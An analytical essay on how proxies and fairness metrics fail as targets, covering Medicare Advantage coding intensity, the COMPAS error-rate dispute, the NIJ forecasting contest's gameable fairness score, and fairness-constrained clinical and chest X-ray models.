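Evidence also suggests that people in private plans are not much sicker than those in traditional Medicare. Oseran and colleagues, in a 2025 study that MedPAC summarises, compared the two groups using laboratory data and medical records. Diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that private plans reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. These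 results do not show how much of the difference comes from private plans recording too much and how much comes from doctors in traditional Medicare recording too little.

Another study in MedPAC's review, by Meyers and colleagues, followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices, many of which share in the insurers' revenue. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and 35 per cent within five. The patients did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. Their health is unlikely to have worsened that much without any change in treatment, so most of the increase probably came from changes in how their diagnoses were recorded.

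Insurers may also exaggerate how serious a condition is. MedPAC found that private plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, but recorded diabetes with complications far more often. Downgrading a robbery to a theft does the reverse, but both are hard to audit because the diabetes or the crime is real and the dispute is over its category.

### A bad proxy and a decaying one

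Spending was already a biased measure of Black patients' needs before any hospital used it to choose patients. The care-management algorithm is therefore an awkward fit for Goodhart's 1975 wording, because no regularity collapsed when hospitals began selecting patients by spending. Instead, the existing bias began to affect who got help.

Medicare Advantage is a much better example of Goodhart's Law. CMS measured the relationship between diagnoses and costs among patients whose doctors gained little by adding a diagnosis, then used it to pay companies that had a strong incentive to add them. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the excess in risk scores remaining after the compulsory cut rose from a low of 2 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent by 2023. The cut grew slightly over that period, but the inflation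 in the scores grew faster.

Medicare's formula and the hospital's model both predict spending. Spending is a sensible label for Medicare, which wants to cover insurers' costs, but it was a biased one for the hospital, which wanted to find people who needed help. A developer cannot tell from a model's predictive accuracy alone whether its label is suitable for its purpose.

The two faults also need different remedies. Comparing cost with illness was enough to expose the hospital's problem, and changing the label alone removed most of it. A better formula for Medicare Advantage will also become less accurate if insurers learn which of the remaining diagnoses raise their payments. The same could happen to a care-management programme that selects patients by their number of chronic conditions, if hospitals were ever paid for each patient they enrolled.

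### Revising the formula

CMS phased in its latest formula, V28, between 2024 and 2026. It removes or limits the extra payment for diagnoses that private plans report much more often than traditional Medicare does. For example, angina no longer raises the payment, and diabetes raises it by the same amount with or without complications, so an insurer gains nothing by recording a more serious form.

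The revision worked better than MedPAC had expected. MedPAC calculated from 2024 data that private plans' scores would be about 9 per cent above traditional levels under V28 alone, compared with 18 per cent under the previous formula. The difference fell most for the insurers that coded most, by an average of 23 percentage points for those more than 25 per cent above traditional levels. It changed little for insurers below traditional levels. The flat 5.9 per cent cut is much cruder, because it also takes money from insurers that never inflated their scores.

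Insurers had warned that lower payments would mean fewer benefits. An analysis cited by KFF found that in the first two years of V28 they offset only 17 to 24 per cent of the expected loss in payments by reducing benefits or raising charges, and absorbed the rest.

The industry disputes the size of the remaining problem. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argued in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS had rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at the legal minimum. This is a weak argument, because an agency can decline to use a power for many reasons, and since 2014 CMS has never cut scores by more than the law required. But MedPAC did overestimate the coding difference for 2025. In March of that year it projected 16 per cent, and it has since lowered the figure to 12 per cent because V28 had a larger effect than it assumed and coding was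 growing more slowly.

The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, objects in *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences* (2026) that the commission still overlooks fundamental differences between the programmes. In a March memo for the group, *MedPAC – with a grain of salt*, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS staff that put the difference at only 1.5 to 2 per cent.

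That figure is compatible with MedPAC's 4 per cent because the two cover different years. According to KFF, CMS staff calculated what the excess would have been in 2022 if V28 had already applied, whereas MedPAC's estimate is for 2026. MedPAC now expects coding to add about 0.7 percentage points a year. Four years of growth at that rate would raise the CMS estimate of 1.5–2 per cent to 4.3–4.8 per cent, slightly above MedPAC's. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, note that estimates vary with the year and method but that few people dispute the direction.

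Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a diagnosis from a chart review will no longer count towards the risk score unless the insurer links it to a particular visit or treatment. The rule does not apply to customers who have just switched insurers. CMS expects the rule to lower payments by about 1.5 per cent.

KFF doubts that the effect will be so large. Only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 lacked such a link, and V28 has already reduced the value of many of them. Insurers can also try harder to find a visit to link each diagnosis to, in which case the rule will change how they document diagnoses more than which diagnoses they claim.

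CMS had also proposed to re-estimate the formula from newer data, with diagnoses from 2023 instead of 2018, but postponed this to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. It left the 5.9 per cent cut unchanged. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, had warned the agency that the coding difference tends to grow when policy does not change. CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5 per cent in 2027, more than the new rule on chart reviews is supposed to lower them.

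## Risk scores in American courts: which fairness metric, and what it can hide

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many judges see a statistical score that estimates the chance that the defendant will get into trouble again. Prisons, parole boards and some sentencing judges use similar scores. Developers usually train them to predict rearrest as a proxy for crime, much as the hospital software used spending as a proxy for illness.

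The best-known dispute over these scores was about how to test them for bias. In 2016 journalists and a software company examined the same score for the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions, though the figures on both sides were broadly right.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from a company then called Northpointe. It runs from 1 to 10, and scores of 5 or more count as medium or high risk. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, used the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014. Journalists matched the scores to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years.

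The journalists treated any medium or high score as a flag. Their sample of 7,214 people included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
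| New arrests among flagged people | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had not flagged. Black defendants were at a disadvantage on both error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

Northpointe replied that the right test was whether flagged defendants in both groups were equally likely to reoffend, rather than whether error rates were equal. Researchers call this property *predictive parity*, and the last row of the table shows that COMPAS nearly met it. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, checked the individual scores and found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race.

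Some critics thought ProPublica had flagged defendants at too low a score, but when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. A more serious criticism came from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which found that a data-processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in the sample. The overall rate of new arrests should have been 36.2 per cent, not 45.1. Correcting this lowers the figures in the last row of the table but hardly changes the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest.

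### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding followed from Northpointe's. The notation here treats a new arrest, for now, as proof of reoffending: p is a group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

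In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first term can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are a score whose flags are never wrong and a score that flags nobody, which has no PPV to compare.

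Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and 500 in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. In both groups the score flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend. In group A it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. In group B it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who will not reoffend, so the rate is about 27 per cent.

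A developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent by wrongly flagging 240 people. To keep 60 per cent of the flags right, the score would also have to flag 360 people correctly. It would then catch 90 per cent of group B's reoffenders but still only 60 per cent of group A's, so the groups would have unequal false negative rates instead.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Even if COMPAS's PPV and false negative rate in each group had matched its overall figures, the false positive rates would have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. Roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica reported therefore follows from the difference in base rates.

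Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel result at about the same time, for scores rather than flags. Their three conditions were calibration, the same average score y for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score x for everyone else. If scores are probabilities, the average score in a calibrated group equals its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

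Better software cannot remove this conflict, so a court that wants a fairness metric has to choose one. A risk score can satisfy whichever metric the court chooses without anyone being treated more fairly.

### Lowering a false positive rate by arresting more people

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine that prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws and that most of the people they charge are Black. These new defendants have a low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants then falls, because the number wrongly flagged as high risk stays the same while the number who do not reoffend grows.

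In the example above, suppose the police arrest another 250 people from group A for minor offences. The score flags none of them, and none reoffends.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 60% |
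| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | 27% |

Group A now matches group B on every rate. Because the base rates are equal, the impossibility result no longer applies, and the score passes both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. Yet the score treats the original 1,000 defendants exactly as before, and 250 more people have an arrest record. A kinder policy, such as no longer arresting people for minor offences, would raise the false positive rate and make the score look more biased.

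No police force is known to have made arrests to improve a fairness figure. But arrest policies change for many other reasons, and an auditor who watched only the false positive rate could mistake the effect of such a change for an improvement in the risk score.

A developer can also lower a group's false positive rate by making the score worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with predictions of violent offences in the Broward data. They assumed that a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 25 per cent, then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in each merged group its average score. Fewer people then reached 25 per cent, and the false positive rate fell.

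The rate for Black defendants matched the rate for white defendants only when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than chance. The usual measure of this, the AUC, fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Black defendants whom the court still detained were selected mostly by chance, rather than because they were especially dangerous.

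A court could keep the same predictions but use a different risk threshold for each race. To equalise false positive rates with the least overall harm, it would have to detain white defendants at a risk of 17 per cent or more and Black defendants at 31 per cent or more. (The paper's text gives these figures for the opposite groups, but its argument works only this way round.) Corbett-Davies and Goel object that white defendants would face too strict a rule, while Black neighbourhoods would suffer more crime by the people released. That would be close to levelling down. However, their conclusion assumes that 25 per cent is the right threshold for everybody, and a Black defendant with a risk of 28 per cent, who would be detained under that threshold but released under the separate ones, would probably not feel worse off.

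### Calibrated scores that leave something out

Calibration guarantees less than it seems to, because a score can be right on average and still ignore facts that distinguish one person from another.

Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of 30 per cent or more. In each of two groups, A and B, 50 defendants with steady jobs have a 10 per cent risk and 50 without steady jobs have a 60 per cent risk. The developer collected employment records only for group B. In group B the score separates the two kinds of defendant, so the court detains 50 people. In group A everyone gets a score of 35 per cent, so the court detains all 100.

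About 35 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, as predicted, so a calibration audit would find nothing wrong. But 50 low-risk people are in jail who would have gone home if they were in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice in which American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, including creditworthy residents. The omission can equally come from inexperience.

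A calibration check also protects only the groups it covers. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but not by sex. Among people who scored 7, fewer than half of the women had a new arrest, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. A woman who scored 7 was about as likely to be arrested again as a man who scored 5. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Wisconsin does use separate versions, and its supreme court approved this in a 2016 case that also concerned the secrecy of COMPAS.

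### Rearrest in place of reoffending

Every metric so far depends on knowing who reoffended, and the records show only whom the police arrested.

Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and the police arrest 30 of them in group A but only 20 in group B. A score trained on these arrests will, on average, rate people in group A as 50 per cent riskier than those in group B, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The score will also be calibrated to rearrest, because 30 and 20 per cent are the true rearrest rates. The false positive rate is no better as a check, because it treats everyone who was not rearrested as not having reoffended, when 10 of those 70 people in group A and 20 of those 80 in group B did reoffend.

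Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this is a serious problem, especially for minor offences such as drug use. They report that researchers consider arrests for violence less vulnerable to it. In Broward County, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. They take this gap as a sign of a real difference between the groups, caused by past discrimination.

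Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *Challenge Accepted?*, are more sceptical of arrests as a label. An arrest does not show that the person committed a crime, and a label that covers any new arrest counts trespassing the same as assault. They note that Black people make up about 33 per cent of Georgia's population and 64 per cent of arrests there. Neither those figures alone nor a risk score trained on the arrests can separate biased policing from different rates of offending.

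Georgia's parole system also has a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, because a person's risk score helps determine how closely parole officers supervise them. If a new prediction of rearrest then uses the supervision level as an input, the prediction will seem to confirm the original score.

### What unequal error rates are evidence of

ProPublica's finding is still meaningful. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a score that serves judges well may look very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

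Chouldechova calculated the size of this burden for a simple case in which all flagged defendants receive one penalty and all others receive a lighter one. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty is then higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 100 days in jail, the Broward rates give a gap of about 21 days per person. That burden is real even if it comes entirely from base rates, because defendants cannot change the records of other people of the same race.

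*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. If a court instead used the score to offer places on a support programme, equalising false positive rates would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants and helping fewer of them. On this view, the metric favoured leniency in the COMPAS case only by coincidence.

This seems a good reason not to equalise false positive rates as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to using them as evidence, because a wrong flag that brings help is not a burden, and so the meaning of a false positive rate depends on what happens to the people flagged.

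In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) similarly considers equality of error rates a meaningful diagnostic, but thinks nobody should treat it, or any other fairness metric, as a constraint to satisfy. Narayanan also asks whether jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would be just if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, a question that comparisons between groups cannot answer.

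### A contest with a fairness prize

In 2021 the research arm of the US Justice Department did make equal false positive rates a target, in a forecasting contest. The National Institute of Justice gave more than 70 teams data on people on parole in Georgia and asked them to predict who would have a new arrest. It offered $723,000 in prizes. Some went to the most accurate forecasts, and others to the highest values of

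(1 − error) × (1 − gap in false positive rates)

where the error is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. The gap is between Black and white people. The organisers chose this metric because a wrong prediction of high risk can lead to excessive supervision, which studies have linked to worse outcomes.

A person was flagged only if their forecast was at least 50 per cent. Only 30 per cent of people had a new arrest in the first year, so few forecasts were that high. A team could lower those few to 49.99 per cent with hardly any effect on the error. Nobody was then flagged, so both false positive rates were zero and there was no fairness penalty.

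Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, compared flagging nobody with more sophisticated ways of balancing the rates. All the methods had almost the same error, about 0.19, and flagging nobody scored at least as well as the others. Their team used this method in the women's category and finished first, third and second in the three rounds. They point out that such a forecast is useless in practice because it identifies no one who needs extra support.

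Andrew Wheeler and Gio Circo, also among the winners, did the same. Wheeler writes in his blog post *New paper* that "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for" with fairness penalties.

The institute's own review found that the winners had much smaller fairness penalties than the average penalised entry, and suggested that models became fairer as they became more accurate. A simpler explanation is that the winners flagged hardly anyone. Jegede and colleagues cite several winning teams who complained that the 50 per cent threshold produced almost no false positives, leaving no disparity to detect. That explanation may not cover every entry, since some winners were penalised.

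Seven of the 26 winning papers questioned whether the results were reliable or useful. One team warned that some of the data seemed to reveal the outcomes. For example, a large number of drug tests could show that a person had stayed out of jail long enough to take them.

### What Kentucky's judges did

A fairness metric for a risk score covers only part of what happens to a defendant, because judges can usually disregard the score. This discretion mattered in Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail, in the hope that more low-risk people would be released without paying bail.

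The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, when there was almost no evidence on how such tools affected jailing, crime or racial disparities. The Intercept (2020) reports her main finding that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson attributed the decline to judges returning to their old habits.

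Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined the same reform more closely. Kentucky's judges already received risk predictions, but from June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. High-risk cases came with no such recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 per cent, even though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges who followed it could share the blame with the legislature if a defendant committed a violent crime after release. However, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how criminal court judges use pretrial scores, starts from the concern that scores which misrepresent risk can undermine the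 legitimacy of the officials who rely on them.

The recommendation also widened a racial gap. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Albright notes that Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also found evidence that judges treated white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score. An audit of the score alone would have missed this gap, since everyone with a given score received the same recommendation.

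### The score in federal prisons

No American court system is known to have trained a risk score to satisfy a racial fairness metric. Wisconsin uses separate versions of its score for men and women, which comes close to tuning for calibration, but by sex rather than race. The closest example involving race is PATTERN, which the federal Bureau of Prisons uses under the First Step Act of 2018. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those who stay at a lower risk level earn 15.

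The law requires a yearly check of whether PATTERN is racially neutral. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. The score predicted new arrests fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. But its general version was not calibrated across racial groups, because it overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

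The National Institute of Justice found that some of the versions of PATTERN that predict violence underpredicted the risk for Black people and Native American men. Lowering every score for Black prisoners would therefore reduce overprediction but worsen this underprediction.

In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs between risk levels. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the planned changes would make many more Black and Hispanic men eligible for classes and work programmes that could lead to earlier release, but that PATTERN would still overestimate reoffending by Black women. According to the 2024 review, the new cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact. But they could not make the tool calibrated, because they changed who gets the extra credit without changing anyone's score.

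Two of PATTERN's official reviewers have since helped build an experimental version that does aim for calibration. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) added a training penalty for any difference between races in the rearrest rate at a given score. Calibration improved, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. It fell most for Hispanic people, from 0.77 to 0.75.

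However, the penalty could lead the procedure to give people *lower* scores for having a more serious criminal record, if that helped to even out the groups. It could also have raised prisoners' scores for taking part in rehabilitation. Hester and colleagues had to add rules that forbade such weights.

They also warn that insisting on perfect calibration would give everyone the same score, which they call "perfectly fair, but no risk assessment". This seems overstated, because a single score is calibrated only if all groups have the same rearrest rate. Giving everyone the same score would still equalise the error rates, as flagging nobody did in the Georgia contest.

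The experimental version still predicts rearrest. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions. Predicting reconviction instead might remove some of the disparity, because convictions require stronger proof than arrests. But people whom the police never arrest are not convicted either, so the new label would keep part of the old bias. When the 2024 review appeared, nobody knew when the data would be ready.

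The version of PATTERN adopted in 2022 was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Justice Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

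## Medical models trained to satisfy a fairness metric

The experimental version of PATTERN had a fairness metric built into its training. Medical researchers have tested the same idea on models that predict readmissions or detect disease in X-rays. It is easier to tell whether anyone has benefited in medicine, because patients usually want an accurate result, while defendants want a low score even if it is wrong.

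### Reporting a metric and imposing it

A hospital that reports a fairness metric trains its model in the ordinary way and then compares the results across groups. If the model misses 10 per cent of ill patients in one group and 30 per cent in another, the hospital can look for the cause. The training data may contain too few patients from the second group, the labels may be wrong, or the disease may be harder to detect in that group, for example because its patients are older.

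A hospital that imposes the metric makes closing the gap part of the procedure that builds the model. Ordinary training adjusts a model until its prediction error is as small as possible. Training with a fairness penalty instead minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If λ is large, the procedure accepts a lot of extra error in exchange for a smaller gap. The reason for the gap plays no part in the calculation, and any change that closes it will do, including one that makes predictions worse for the group that had been better served.

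A fairness metric is a measure when developers only report it, but becomes a target when it is imposed on a model. Many developers do not report one. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, notes that most studies report only overall performance, which hides any differences between groups.

### Separate thresholds, then coin flips

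A developer can also adjust a finished model to satisfy a fairness metric. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and a method for achieving it this way. They preferred it to demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor violates whenever base rates differ between groups.

Suppose a model gives each patient a score and the hospital flags everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. Each group has its own curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

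To match only the true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, the hospital can choose a separate threshold for each group. Equalised odds also requires the false positive rates to match, so both groups must be at the same point on the graph. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful.

Hardt and colleagues then add randomness. The hospital sets two thresholds for a group, flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for each patient in between. Coin flips can bring a group's results down to a point below its curve, but they don't make the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. If one group's curve lies entirely below the other's, the best the hospital can do under equalised odds is give both groups the results of the worse-served group.

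The invented figures below describe a disease detector that gives only a yes or a no. Each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The detector is less accurate for group B, perhaps because the disease causes different symptoms in that group.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Ill, missed | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 270 | 270 |
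| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 630 | 630 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |

The hospital cannot raise group B to group A's level. It could catch 90 per cent of B's ill patients by flagging two-thirds of B's unflagged patients at random, but it would then also flag 77 per cent of B's healthy patients. It can instead lower group A to B's level by reversing the detector's result for a random quarter of A's patients. On average, this gives the results in the middle column.

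The detector now satisfies equalised odds, but in group A 20 more ill people go untreated and 180 more healthy people are treated unnecessarily, while nobody in group B is better off. This is an example of levelling down, and it is also the best solution the constraint allows if, say, a missed case counts as ten units of harm and a false alarm as one. Group A's total harm then rises from 190 to 570 units, matching group B's total, which stays the same. Flagging nobody or flagging everybody would also satisfy equalised odds, but would cause 1,000 or 900 units of harm, respectively, in each group.

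Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in tying everyone's results to those of the worst-served group, because it gives the organisation using the model a reason to collect better data on that group. This is plausible for a bank, which loses money when it misjudges borrowers. In the hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients in group A, so the incentive works only if the hospital cares about that harm or has to pay for it.

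### From a person's potential to the benefit of a decision

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that anyone who imposes a fairness metric must assume that it is an exception to Goodhart's Law and will stay a good measure after it becomes a constraint. To find out when that might be true, they follow a person through four steps and describe how inequality between groups can enter at each one. Their framework extends an earlier one by Hertweck and colleagues that stopped at the decision.

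| Step | Source of inequality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From potential to actual trait | Circumstances | Poor access to good food makes a disease more common in one group |
| From trait to record | Measurement | Doctors have tended to miss the disease in one group |
| From record to decision | The model | The recorded symptoms are less informative for one group |
| From decision to benefit | Different needs | A false alarm does more harm to people in poor health |

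A constraint can achieve fairness if it matches the source of the inequality. Suppose two groups of job applicants have equal potential, but unjust circumstances have left one group with weaker CVs, and every applicant would benefit from an interview. Demographic parity is then a defensible aim, and a separate threshold for each group can achieve it. Or suppose biased managers have lowered every appraisal score in one group by the same amount. Lowering that group's threshold by that amount cancels the bias exactly.

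Demographic parity does harm when the assumptions fail. If a disease is more common in one group because its members cannot get good food, demographic parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer of them. If the disease often causes no symptoms in one group and records understate how common it is, demographic parity would require doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing which ones are ill. Equalised odds does not help in that case either, because the hospital has to calculate its error rates from the same faulty records.

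Equalised odds is most defensible when base rates are equal, the records are accurate and the model is worse for one group. The invented example meets these conditions, so its gap in error rates is good evidence that the detector works badly for group B. But under these conditions, Hardt's method can close the gap only by making the detector worse for the other group.

Weerts and colleagues allow an exception where places are limited. If a company can interview only 20 people, wrongly rejecting someone from an advantaged group frees a place for someone else. The care-management programmes that relied on predicted spending also had limited places, so the levelling-down objection would be weaker there than for a disease detector.

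They also object to the coin flips because two patients with identical records can get different results, and the hospital can give neither a reason. Limiting the coin flips to patients with middling scores helps only if such scores indicate borderline cases, and the method doesn't limit how wide the middle range can be, so in the extreme it could cover a whole group.

The argument by Weerts and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that fairness metrics are "particularly sensitive" to Goodhart's Law. They base the conclusion on the metrics being simple versions of complicated moral ideas, but good care is also a complicated idea, and they do not compare fairness metrics with waiting times or death rates. Their examples are deliberately simplified, but still show how a constraint can destroy the value of a fairness metric without any dishonesty. The gap between A and B indicated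 that B was badly served, and the hospital's intervention closed the gap while leaving B served exactly as badly as before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the causal variant of Goodhart's Law.

### Experiments with hospital records and X-rays

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested fairness penalties on three American databases, covering 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million people with insurance claims records, and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race, sex or age), they penalised violations of demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, setting the penalty's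 weight, λ, to ten values from 0.001 to 10.

Without a penalty, the models predicted outcomes much better for some groups than for others. For readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients. As the researchers raised the penalty for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity, predictions got steadily worse for every group, with few exceptions, and calibration generally got worse too. In one case, the strongest penalty was supposed to equalise predictions for men and women who would be readmitted, but the difference grew by about a fifth.

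The demographic parity penalty had more varied effects. It sometimes did as much damage as the other penalties and sometimes changed little. For readmission at Stanford, it raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but this gain for the worst-served group may be due to chance. The database had only 7,813 Black patients, and the researchers tested on a random tenth of all patients. At the recorded readmission rate, the test group would have included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted.

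Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the cost of fairness, compared with methods that set a fixed limit on the gap.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on about 600,000 chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford. The models detected fractures, collapsed lungs or the absence of any disease. Strong penalties achieved equalised odds between racial groups, but the AUC fell sharply and calibration worsened. The only gains for any group were in one error rate, and they came with losses in the other. When the researchers instead chose the version of each model with the best AUC for its worst-served group, the penalties were weak and hardly narrowed the gaps.

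The study also found that many of the labels, which a computer program had produced from radiologists' written reports, were wrong. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had marked as showing no disease, and agreed with only 64.1 per cent of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, and the models' performance followed the same pattern. An equalised odds constraint across age groups would therefore equalise how well the models match the program's faulty labels, not how well they find disease. In the care-management case, choosing a better label did more for Black patients than such a constraint could have. Zhang and colleagues add that some of the age gap may be unavoidable, because older patients often have several illnesses at once.

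### Moving a fair model to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reported better results at first. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. Models can infer a patient's race, sex and age from a chest X-ray, and those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The rate of missed enlarged hearts, for instance, differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Some training methods closed that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

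This seems to contradict the earlier X-ray study, which has two of the same authors. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues looked at only one error rate for each task. Developers can equalise one error rate by shifting all of a group's scores up or down, as with equal opportunity. This keeps patients within the group in the same order, so the group's AUC doesn't change, but it harms calibration. In the models that predicted the absence of disease, smaller fairness gaps were associated with larger differences in calibration between groups and with lower precision.

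The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but this was not true of fairness. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 in one combination and −0.50 in another.

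In one example they moved a model in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford it was about equally likely to wrongly label ill men and ill women as healthy, so a developer could truthfully have certified it as fair there. In Boston the rate of this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of about three points.

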